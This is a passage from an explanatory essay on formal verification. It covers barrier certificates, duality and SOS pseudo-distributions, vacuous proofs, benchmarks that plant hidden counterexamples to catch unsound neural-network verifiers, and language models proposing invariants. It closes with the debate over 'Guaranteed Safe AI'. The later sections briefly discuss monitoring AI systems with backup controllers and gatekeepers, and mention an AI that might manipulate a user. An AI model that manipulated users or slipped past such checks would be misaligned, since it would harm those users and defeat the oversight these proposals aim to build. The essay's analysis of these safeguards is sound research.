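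The real system can't remove a server, so this sequence of states is not a real failure. Karbyshev and colleagues developed a search for such sequences, and *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (Feldman, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) builds on it. The search works backwards from a bad state, which it treats as a pattern that may occur inside larger states. If it can show that the pattern never occurs, it records this as a "for every" fact. Otherwise it tries a pattern that could come one step earlier. Either the recorded facts add up to an invariant, or the chain of patterns reaches an initial state, which proves that no invariant made of "for every" facts exists. One can then check all real runs of the same length to find out whether the chain also corresponds to a real failure.

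This search can also run forever, and Feldman and colleagues report that existing methods often do on distributed protocols. They have the user describe the phases of the protocol. In a database that moves keys between machines, for example, each key is either owned by a machine or in transit. Their tool then works out facts for each phase, such as that no machine owns a key in transit, or shows why these phases can't yield a proof. In most of their examples, this worked better than the same kind of search without phases.

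A proof that the template is empty doesn't tell the user which restriction to lift. The method in *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) responds to an unreal sequence by adding *predicates*, the basic statements from which it builds invariants. If what's missing is "there exists", this never helps, and the method keeps examining larger cases and getting the same predicates.

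### Distributions that defeat every polynomial

In an earlier example, the initial states were 1, 3 and 5 and the unsafe states were 2 and 4. Counting roots showed that no polynomial barrier of degree 3 or lower exists. Weighted averages can also prove this, using weights of 1/8, 6/8 and 1/8 for the initial states, in that order, and 1/2 for each unsafe state.

| Average of | x | x² | x³ | x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
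| Initial states | 3 | 10 | 36 | 139 |
| Unsafe states | 3 | 10 | 36 | 136 |

A polynomial of degree 3 or lower therefore has the same average over both sets. A barrier must be at most 0 on every initial state and above 0 on every unsafe one, so its two averages must differ, which rules out degree 3 or lower. The averages of x⁴ do differ, so this argument doesn't rule out a degree-4 barrier, and one exists.

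Mathematicians call this relationship *duality*. When the search for a function fails, a search for distributions can explain why. If the system's movement matters, the explanation also needs an *occupation measure*, which records how much time the runs spend in each part of the state space. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Autonomous System via Occupation Measures* (2019) describes these distributions by the averages of polynomials up to a chosen degree, and the dual problem is an SOS search. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) also starts from distributions, and its dual amounts to a search for a time-dependent barrier.

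With SOS, the explanation may involve a distribution that doesn't exist. The dual problem contains only a list of supposed averages, one for each monomial. It requires the average of every square up to the chosen degree to be non-negative. Any real distribution meets this requirement, but so do some lists that no distribution could produce. *Algorithmic Thresholds for Refuting Random Polynomial Systems* (2021) calls the objects behind such lists *pseudo-distributions*.

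Henrion (2025), in *Positively not SOS*, uses them to prove that particular polynomials are not sums of squares. Either a polynomial is a sum of squares, or some list gives every square a non-negative average and the polynomial a negative one. For Motzkin's polynomial, M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, the following list meets Henrion's conditions:

- 1 for the constant 1
- 2 for x² and y²
- 6.5 for x⁴ and y⁴
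- 1.5 for x²y², x⁴y² and x²y⁴
- 52 for x⁶ and y⁶
- 0 for every other monomial up to degree 6.

The "average" of M is then 1.5 + 1.5 − 4.5 + 1 = −0.5. A sum of squares can't have a negative average under this list, so M is not a sum of squares. But M is never negative, so no real distribution can have these averages.

The contradiction is easy to find by hand. The list gives (x² + y² − 4)² an average of exactly 0, so in a real distribution every state would lie on the circle x² + y² = 4. On that circle, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ equals 4x²y², so its average should be 6, but the list gives 3. The SOS search doesn't detect this because it uses only squares up to degree 6.

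This helps to interpret "infeasible", which SOS software reports both when the template contains no valid polynomial and when it contains one that can't be proved valid using sums of squares. The weights on the states 1 to 5 rule out every polynomial up to degree 3, so the engineer needs a higher degree or another proof rule. A pseudo-distribution that corresponds to no real distribution rules out only the SOS proof, so another way of checking the same polynomials might succeed.

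SOS software normally calculates with rounded numbers, so an "infeasible" result is not itself a proof. Henrion proves that if a non-negative polynomial with rational coefficients isn't a sum of squares, a list of rational numbers can show this, and anyone can check the list exactly.

### Proofs that hold for an empty reason

A successful proof needs a different kind of test. Suppose a specification requires a valve to close one step after a pressure alarm sounds. If a wiring fault in the model keeps the alarm from ever sounding, the property is true and the proof is correct. Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification in the 1990s, called this a *vacuous* pass. They test for this by replacing part of the property and checking whether the result changes. Here one would replace "the valve closes" with something impossible. If the proof still succeeds, the alarm never sounds in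 the model.

The same thing can happen with a neural network. The example network from the earlier sections has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its outputs always lie between 1 and 2. Suppose somebody wants to prove the absurd claim that the output is always above 5, and swaps the limits of the first input by mistake:

```
(assert (and (<= 1.0 X0) (<= X0 -1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
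(assert (<= Y0 5.0))
```

The query describes a counterexample, but no network can satisfy it because no number is both at least 1 and at most −1. A verifier that follows the rules will therefore report that the property holds.

One can catch the mistake by deleting the last line and running the verifier again. Any permitted input then satisfies the query, so the verifier should find one at once. For simple limits like these, a short script that compares each lower limit with its upper limit is enough. Version 2.0 of the language allows conditions that link several inputs, which can make a contradiction harder to see.

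A region can also be nearly useless even though it contains inputs. Roy and colleagues illustrate the syntax of version 1.0 with a query that limits each input to the range from 0 to 0, so a proof would cover only a single point. If an engineer enters distances in feet for an ACAS Xu network that expects rescaled numbers, the query passes the vacuity test because the region is not empty, but the network will never receive any of those inputs in flight.

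### Breaking the system on purpose

Another test is to change the system and see whether the proof still succeeds. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi use this to measure how much of a hardware design a specification covers. They flip the value of one signal in one state of the design and check the property again. If the property still holds, it doesn't depend on that signal in that state, so the state counts as uncovered for that signal.

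If kx replaces x/2 in the model of the cooling machine part, the certificate x − 1.5 remains valid for every k from 0 to 1, so the proof doesn't depend on how fast the part cools. At k = 1.1 it fails, because 1.5 becomes 1.65. Still, a small error in the model does no harm if someone only wants the part to stay below 2. But the proof doesn't show that the part will be cool after ten steps, which a technician might also expect.

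Tests like this would have exposed several of the gaps in the previous section. If the aircraft could turn only half as fast, all proofs of the ten ACAS Xu properties would still be valid, because the properties cover only the networks. The proofs therefore can't rule out collisions. If someone had put a deliberate error into the rounding step in libcrux that the prover was set to accept unchecked, the prover would still have accepted the code.

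For a neural network, a simple test is to check whether the proved property also holds for a network that always gives the same answer. Such a network is useless, but it is monotone, globally robust, and fair in the sense that similar applicants get the same decision. So proofs of these properties need to come with some evidence that the network does its job.

### Testing the verifier

These tests assume that the verifier is right when it reports a proof. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

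*SoundnessBench* tests for this with networks that contain known counterexamples. To build one, the researchers choose a point near the edge of the permitted region and train the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then run much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every counterexample these attacks find. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 remained hidden. Each lies in a tiny region of misclassified inputs. In one network where every input may change by up to 0.5, moving the counterexamples by an average of 0.00026 is enough to restore the right answer.

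Three well-known verifiers "proved" properties that these counterexamples violate. For one network with nine counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of all nine properties. Both tools calculate bounds with the same library, which handled *average pooling* (a layer that averages neighbouring values) correctly only if the averaged blocks did not overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have fixed this. Marabou's 2023 version reported false proofs for 19 of 20 vision-transformer problems, and its developers suspect a fault in how it works with the optimiser Gurobi. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version made no such errors on the networks they supported.

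The competition now includes a version of the benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. These are the 2026 results for its 60 problems:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The best verifiers are now good at finding the hidden counterexamples, which they almost always missed in the original study, though the networks were different. The results are weaker evidence about false proofs, because a penalty can mean either a wrong answer or just a missing counterexample file. The 14 proofs count as correct because no tool produced a valid counterexample, which is the weakness the benchmark was meant to remove.

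*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) stated that every problem in the benchmark had a counterexample, so any proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 description says only that some problems have one. The 14 properties may be true, but readers can't tell from the published scores. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the standard in future competitions.

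In 2026 the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT came tenth overall, and on a benchmark of larger image classifiers it proved 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127. ACT may have found a method that suits transformers, and it has a built-in check that compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network. But the proposers of the transformer benchmark had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's team did not list SoundnessBench among its benchmarks.

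The competition's 100 logic puzzles test for both kinds of error, since their author knows which of them have solutions. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 true properties and NNV proved none, so the true properties they missed were failed searches. Having verifiers write out each proof for a separate program to check would be a more thorough remedy for false proofs, and the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

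### Looking for failures in the whole system

*Falsification* searches for failures without needing a certificate. A program simulates the complete system, measures how close each run comes to a failure, and adjusts the starting conditions to bring the next run closer. For two aircraft, it could try to reduce the shortest distance between them. This works with software that no verifier supports, and engineers can replay every failure it finds. With a physical prototype, it can also reveal effects missing from the model. For example, a cooling part next to a motor overheats in the test even if nobody has modeled the motor.

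A system may still be unsafe when falsification finds nothing. Bak and Tran's 300 million random simulations missed the collisions at the highest speeds, though a guided search might have done better. Falsification also needs a definition of failure. A search that minimises the distance between two aircraft will not detect that the system steers one of them towards a third.

People have the same difficulty when they choose how to break a system on purpose. An engineer who varies only the cooling rate k will conclude that the proof for the machine part is robust. Adding enough heat at every step would break the proof, but the engineer has to think of trying that, because no test of the original formula would show that there is a motor nearby.

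## Does letting machines choose the template remove the limit?

Neural networks and language models can now do much of the work of choosing a template, such as deciding what an engineer should try after polynomials of degree 4 yield no certificate. They find certificates that fixed templates miss. But a candidate certificate proves nothing until a program has checked it for every state, and this check gets harder as the system and the candidate grow. The proof also still covers only the property and the model that people supplied, so machine-chosen templates don't fix anything people left out of either.

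### Proposing and checking in turns

To find a certificate, a computer has to find parameters for which the conditions hold in every state. Solvers are slow at finding such parameters directly, so *counterexample-guided synthesis* splits the search in two. A learner looks for parameters that work on a short list of states, and a verifier looks for a state where those parameters fail.

The cooling machine part's temperature halves at every step. The initial states run from 0 to 1, the unsafe states are those above 2, and the template is x − c. Suppose the learner's list contains the initial state 0 and the unsafe state 5, and the learner always sets c halfway between the highest initial state and the lowest unsafe state on its list.

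1. The learner proposes x − 2.5.
2. The verifier finds the unsafe state 2.2, where this function is negative.
3. The learner adds 2.2 to its list and proposes x − 1.1.
4. The verifier finds no state that breaks a condition, so x − 1.1 is a certificate.

The counterexample 2.2 excludes every c from 2.2 upwards, not just the 2.5 that the learner tried. The loop may still run forever. For example, if the learner always put c just below the lowest unsafe state on its list, and the verifier returned 2.2, then 2.1, then 2.05 and so on, c would approach 2 without reaching it.

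### Neural barrier certificates

In a *neural barrier certificate*, the function B is a neural network whose weights are the parameters. The learner trains the network on sampled states, using a loss that is zero when every sampled state satisfies the barrier conditions. After training, the network is a fixed formula, which an SMT solver can check.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* follows this process for an artificial system with two variables, whose equations contain exponentials and squared sines. The network has one hidden layer of four neurons, two computing sines and two computing cosines. After training on 1,000 sampled states, the network was positive on part of the initial region, and the solver returned a counterexample. The researchers added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained the network. The second candidate passed. It is a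 sum of sines and cosines, so no polynomial template contains it.

This certificate also needed the looser k-inductive rule, with k = 2, which lets B rise by up to 0.1 in a single step. Under the strict rule, the solver rejected the same network because of states near (0.639, −2). With the published coefficients, B rises there from about −0.201 to −0.198. Both values are negative, so these states don't violate the original "if … then" rule, which only requires B to stay at or below 0.

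### What universal approximation guarantees

People often justify neural certificates with the *universal approximation theorem*. By this theorem, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every ε > 0, some neural network stays within ε of the function. In discrete time, if a continuous barrier meets its conditions with a margin, a network that approximates it closely enough is a barrier too. In continuous time, the network must also approximate the barrier's derivatives.

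On a bounded region, every robustly safe system has a polynomial certificate of some degree, so using neural networks doesn't make any more of these systems certifiable. However, a neural network certificate can be much smaller than a polynomial one.

In an earlier example, the initial states were 1, 3 and 5, the unsafe states were 2 and 4, and every step led to 0. A polynomial barrier needs degree 4. A network with ReLU activations can compute

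B(x) = 0.5 − ||x − 3| − 1|,

which is −0.5 at 1, 3 and 5, 0.5 at 2 and 4, and −1.5 at 0. Each absolute value folds the number line in half. For the states 1 to 9, where 2, 4, 6 and 8 are unsafe, a polynomial needs degree 8, but the network needs only one more fold: 0.5 − |||x − 5| − 2| − 1|. Every further fold doubles the number of unsafe states that the network can separate from their neighbours.

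Each fold can also double the number of straight pieces in the function's graph, and so double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. The theorem guarantees that some network is close enough, but not that this network is small, that training will find it, or that a solver can check it in time. With a richer class of functions, the size of the network and the number of variables in the system therefore become the limit.

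### Checking during training

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier. Its training program bounds the network's output over the whole initial set and the whole unsafe set, much as a relaxation does for a classifier, instead of evaluating the network at sampled states. It also covers the surface where B = 0 with small sets and bounds the rate at which B changes on each. The loss measures how far these bounds are from proving the conditions, so once it reaches zero, the network is a certificate.

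The method solved all 13 test problems, which had up to nine variables, in each of ten attempts. Fossil, a counterexample-guided tool by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, succeeded in seven of ten attempts on a problem with six variables and eight of ten on one with eight. Fossil was slower on nine of the 13 problems, though on one system with exponential terms it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. A tool that searches for polynomials with sums of squares solved six problems. One of its failures came from describing regions as boxes, not from using polynomials, because no box fits tightly around an unsafe region shaped like a parabola.

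People still had to choose the size of the network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three sizes on three of the systems, with four ways of dividing up the state space. These are the success rates under the best of the four:

| System | One layer | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 variables | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Polynomial, 3 variables | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| With exponential terms, 2 variables | 0% | 60% | 90% |

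The largest network was the best choice for the third system but the worst for the first. The five-layer network failed to certify a linear system in at least half of the attempts, while a single-layer network certified it in every attempt, presumably because a deeper network is harder to train and to bound.

One round of training takes time proportional to the number of small sets that cover the surface B = 0. In a system with n variables, halving the width of these sets can multiply their number by up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 256 for nine variables.

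### Using the structure of the system

Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for *monotone* systems, where raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. Some traffic models have this property, since more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. The set of unsafe states must also be *upper closed*, meaning that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under these two assumptions, the system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate.

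A verifier then needs to check only the corners of boxes. The cooling part is monotone, and so is the certificate x − 1.5. In the box of states from 1 to 2, the highest state moves to 1, where the certificate is negative, and every other state moves to a state below 1. One evaluation of the system is therefore enough to check the step condition for the whole box, even if the system's equations are unknown and the evaluation comes from a simulator.

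This method certified an oscillator network based on a European power grid, with 13,659 variables, in about 13 minutes. For a model of interacting populations, Fossil took 47.5 seconds with two species and found no certificate within 12 hours with three or more. The new method handled 2,000 species in about a minute. The number of variables can't be the whole explanation for Fossil's failures, because it certified a system with nine variables in the tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues.

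The computation the method needs grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes stays the same, and some systems need many boxes. On a traffic model with two variables, a one-step proof rule failed with four boxes and succeeded with 103,000. For the version with 1,000 variables, the researchers used a rule with a 50,000-step lookahead.

Alavi and colleagues also designed a special type of monotone network. It certified the traffic model in about nine minutes and the population model in about one minute, while two standard types with about the same number of parameters failed to certify either model within 12 hours. They prove that their networks can approximate any monotone function that is continuous and has bounded derivatives, but the certificate in their completeness proof is discontinuous. The two theorems together therefore don't guarantee that every safe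 monotone system has a certificate of this type.

People also have to know that the system is monotone and that the unsafe set is upper closed. The unsafe set is not upper closed if cold as well as heat can damage a part.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

If a new obstacle appears in a robot's surroundings, the old certificate no longer covers everything the robot must avoid. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the old certificate and controller wherever nothing has changed and searches for a new certificate in a box around the obstacle. The method also checks that the two certificates fit together where the robot enters and leaves the box.

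The method first reuses every layer of an existing neural certificate except the last. The new certificate is then a weighted sum of functions that the old network learned, and only the weights are unknown. This is a template in the usual sense, but training chose the functions. For a fixed controller, a linear program can decide whether suitable weights exist, using slightly stricter conditions on a grid of states. If none exist, the method also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it trains a new local certificate and controller.

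The researchers added five obstacles in each of four simulated environments, and the method handled all of them. Complete retraining usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit. In the only three cases where it did, the repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, an average of 17.3. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the originals.

The learned functions could be a poor template. In two of the environments, the functions from the original certificate did not produce a repair in time for any reported obstacle. Functions from a certificate that the method had already repaired for an earlier obstacle produced one in less than 15 seconds.

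Lv and colleagues call the reused certificate a "template". In work on *proof sharing* between neural networks, the word has yet another meaning: a set of intermediate values for which a verifier has already proved the rest of the property. If the values in a new query fall inside this set and the later layers are the same, the verifier can skip the remaining steps. Otherwise, it carries out the proof as usual. This kind of template saves time but doesn't change which properties are true or provable.

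### Language models that propose certificates

Experienced engineers often guess a suitable function from the form of the equations. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do the same on 100 systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of the systems, the model also had to design a controller.

The framework first looks for a similar problem it has already solved and shows this to the model as an example. It tests each proposed certificate on 5,000 sampled states and, if none violates a condition, passes the certificate to an SMT solver. If a certificate fails, the model gets the violated conditions and counterexamples and can try again, with up to five rounds and four refinements in each.

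| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Of Claude's 90 successes, 49 came from the first proposal, 14 from refinements in the first round and 27 from later rounds. Part of the improvement may come from the stored examples, which help most when problems in the benchmark resemble each other.

Some of the problems are easy. In one discrete-time example, each step turns the state by 90 degrees and divides its distance from the origin by 100. The certificate x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 is an obvious choice. In another, the model can set a separate control input of any size for each of four variables, so it can push them all towards zero.

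The ten unsolved systems combine trigonometric and exponential terms in complicated ways. In some cases, Claude never proposed a function that met all the conditions. In others, it proposed a candidate, but the solvers timed out or could not decide whether it was valid. A better proposer would fix the first kind of failure, but it would help with the second only by finding certificates that are easier to check.

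Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-5.6-Sol Pro, for example, found the cubic system of Liu and Fitzsimmons.

### Adding to the list of predicates

Tools that find program invariants could extend their own templates long before language models existed. In *predicate abstraction*, a tool adds predicates whenever its analysis finds an apparent path to an unsafe state but the program can't follow that path.

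The earlier loop starts at (0, 0) and repeatedly replaces (x, y) with (x + 1, y + x). If only (2, 2) is unsafe, a few predicates about the first steps, such as "x = 1" and "y ≤ 0", are enough to prove the loop safe. If every state off the curve 2y = x(x − 1) is unsafe, a tool that adds only linear predicates will never finish, because no finite combination of them describes the curve. The tool chooses its own predicates, but only from the linear ones that people allowed it to use. A language model is not restricted to linear predicates and could propose the equation for the curve immediately.

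### Language models and program invariants

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested how well language models find such invariants, using 210 problems with known invariants. GPT-4o solved 49 per cent when given instructions and 50 attempts per problem. It solved 76 per cent when given solved examples of similar problems instead of the instructions.

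Combining the two raised the figure to 78 per cent, but this excludes the 53 per cent of prompts that were too long for the model, so the 76 per cent result is more useful. Neither figure measures how often the models would succeed on problems with no known invariant.

GPT-4o was much worse at correcting mistakes. It was given 420 of its own wrong invariants, and it repaired 6 per cent when shown the verifier's error message and 16 per cent when also shown the values of the variables at which the invariant failed.

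A counterexample shows that an invariant is wrong, but not which step in the reasoning behind it is faulty. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LORIS, a tool that looks for that step. In the paper's example, a variable a starts at 0, and a loop adds or subtracts 1 in each of m passes. The property to prove is that a ends between −m and m.

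GPT-4o proposed that the variable a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, where j counts the passes from 1. This is true but insufficient, because nothing in the proposal limits how large j can be. When the researchers told the model only that its invariant was insufficient, the model proposed "a lies between −m and m" instead. This is not inductive, since another pass could take a from m to m + 1.

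LORIS prompts the model to explain why its invariant should be sufficient, uses a model to translate each step of the explanation into logic, and checks the steps with an SMT solver. In this example, the faulty step was "j is greater than m, so j equals m + 1". Given this feedback, the model added the missing fact that j is at most m + 1, and the proof succeeded.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 small C programs in at least one of five runs, 140 only after feedback. On 50 programs with non-linear properties, it solved 47 with the best models. These results contrast with the low repair rates in the 2025 study, which suggests that the type of feedback matters. However, the programs and models also differ, and LORIS can give feedback several times.

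In one of the failures, the model did not find a proof that an old template, convex polyhedra, can express. The program has four variables that start at 0, and the property to prove is that if x ≥ 4, then y > 2. One branch of the loop reverses the sign of y, which would make the property false, but it runs only if y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. This never happens, because z always equals 10w and y is never more than 100x, so the branch would require y > 10w = z ≥ 100x ≥ y. Together, z = 10w, y ≤ 100x and y ≥ x form an inductive invariant that proves the property, and a convex polyhedron can describe it because all three constraints are linear.

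### Combining a language model with a search

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, leave less to the language model. It proposes only basic statements, and a conventional search combines them. The search follows ICE, an older framework for learning invariants from counterexamples, which come in these forms:

- A starting state that the candidate excludes. The next candidate must include it.
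- A state that the candidate includes although the loop ends there with a wrong result. The next candidate must exclude it.
- A state that the candidate includes, together with a next state that it excludes. The next candidate must include both or exclude the first.

LimICE builds the invariant one fact at a time, and each new fact may rely on the earlier ones. For the loop with the unsafe state (2, 2), the following sequence would work:

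1. x ≥ 0
2. x ≠ 0 or y ≤ 0
3. x ≠ 1 or y ≤ 0
4. x ≠ 2 or y ≤ 1

Each fact holds at the start, and each pass preserves it as long as the earlier ones hold. The last one excludes (2, 2).

The search builds clauses that join at most two statements with "or", so people have again chosen a template. If the search fails, LimICE switches to an older method that learns a decision tree from the counterexamples.

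LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 non-linear ones, at least 86 more linear and 27 more non-linear problems than any of the tools without a language model. With a small model of seven billion parameters, it solved 326 linear and 32 non-linear problems. The LORIS tests include 313 of the same linear programs and the same 50 non-linear ones. Since these programs have been public for years, the models' training data may include some of them, along with suitable invariants.

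### What people still choose

In all of these systems, people supply the safety property. Lv and colleagues assume that the robot's cameras and sensors report each new obstacle. If they miss one, the repaired certificate will be valid for the reported obstacles, but the robot may hit the missed one.

People also supply the model, even where the method is supposed to work with an unknown system. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* derives the equations from a single recorded run, but somebody has to provide a list of every term they might contain. The paper's example has six terms, and noise-free measurements of seven consecutive states are enough to calculate their coefficients.

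If the list of candidate terms leaves out one that the system needs, the method can certify a wrong model. Suppose the cooling part sits next to the motor that adds 1.2 at every step, and an engineer lists only the term x, with no constant. In a test run the part starts at 10, and its next temperature is 10/2 + 1.2 = 6.2. The method fits the model x(t+1) = 0.62x(t), for which x − 1.5 is a valid certificate, but the real part still overheats. One more measurement would have revealed the error, because the part's next temperature is 4.3 and the model gives about 3.8.

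People also choose the proof rule. A search program could try several values of k or several types of certificate, but people have to prove that each rule implies safety, or check a machine's proof that it does.

The certificate still depends on the checker. In set-based training, the checker is the code that calculates the bounds, so a mistake there could produce a loss of zero for an invalid certificate. In *BarrierBench*, a language model selects the solver and may replace a function with a Taylor approximation, a polynomial that is close to the function near a given point. The solver's proof then applies to the original system only if someone has bounded the approximation error.

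AI systems now write verifiers as well. An AI coding agent wrote most of the one that came second in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. That result is strong evidence that the verifier finds many correct answers, but weaker evidence that all its proofs are valid, because the competition can miss false ones. If a small separate program could check the proofs, it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

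## Do the same limits apply to general-purpose AI systems?

The same limits apply, and omissions are harder to avoid. There is no agreed list of bad states for a language model that answers questions and writes code, and its effects depend on what people do with its answers. Mathematical logic also limits systems that need proofs about their own successors, because a fixed proof system can be unable to prove that a safe successor is safe, however long it searches.

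### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Such a guarantee needs a *world model* that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The example of the cooling machine part from the earlier sections has all three.

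| | Cooling part | Chatbot | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The temperature halves, plus heat from 0 to D | How users react to advice, and what follows | Which effects to include, and in how much detail |
| Specification | Never above 2 | No harmful advice | What counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Verifier | A solver that checks a barrier certificate | A proof, or a bound on the probability of harm | The kind of guarantee, and how far ahead it reaches |

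Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a model formally verified against the laws of physics. The highest-ranked specification encodes everything people might want in every situation.

As an example, the paper describes two versions of a machine that makes DNA to order. In the modest version, the machine provably can't make certain pathogens. A program could do this by comparing each order with a list, but it would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list. The ambitious version would accept an order only if its risk of harmful use is provably below some limit, which requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demands of such biological specifications to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

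### Objections and replies

Harm is hard to define, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could write a specification using something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that optimises strongly to meet that specification can still do harm.

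They reply that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system when they can't define it for a component. For example, engineers can easily write a rule about the distance between a car and nearby people, but not a rule for recognising people in a picture. A general assistant has no quantity comparable to that distance, because it might help with a tax return and then with a chemistry experiment.

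Another option is a conservative specification, which requires more than safety does, for example that the AI have no incentive to influence anything outside itself. Most useful assistants would fail this test even if they were safe, so a conservative specification omits less but leads to more failed proofs. AI systems could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. People would still have to decide which result is right, but judging a concrete case is easier than writing a definition.

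In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects to the world model because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules, and even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would include this uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

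With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this bound falls to 92 per cent after a day and below 8 per cent after 30 days. The system may be much safer than that, since an error in the model needn't cause harm. But somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which no proof about the model can do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible reactions and having the verifier check them all. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proponents, asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set contains everything a person might conceivably do after reading a message, almost no message can be proved harmless. If it contains only reasonable reactions, it may exclude the reaction of the person the AI manipulates. Overly broad sets also limit what convex relaxations of neural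 networks can prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But a verifier has to cover every output the system might produce, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where outsiders can challenge them.

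The proposal is also less absolute than some critics suggest. Martinez Suñe points out that it doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. Another commenter on the proponents' reply objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

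However, the guarantee applies only to the model, and a monitor checks whether the model matches the real system. In the example of the cooling part and the unmodelled motor, a thermometer would reveal the error one step before the part overheats. For a chatbot, the effects of bad advice may appear months later, or somewhere the developer never looks.

In the comments under Dickson's essay, an advocate of provable safety replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. That works well for programs with a clear task. Certified training applies the same idea to neural networks, but it substantially reduces accuracy even on small images.

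### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme aimed to show that AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

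In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explains that it expected many of the planned AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help.

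In the thesis, Ammann writes that building the tools around any single modelling language would limit what people could use them for. The programme is therefore developing a common mathematical foundation on which users can define and combine their own languages, including for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. This should let people express more properties and systems, but they will still have to choose which ones to express.

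There is good evidence for the narrower goal. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Its list of possible applications includes power grids, medical devices and cryptography, but no general-purpose assistant.

### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

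Language models are *transformers*, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of the input. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks are right for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

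The researchers wanted to prove lower bounds on this accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, this number is at most the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by how much computation its program needs.

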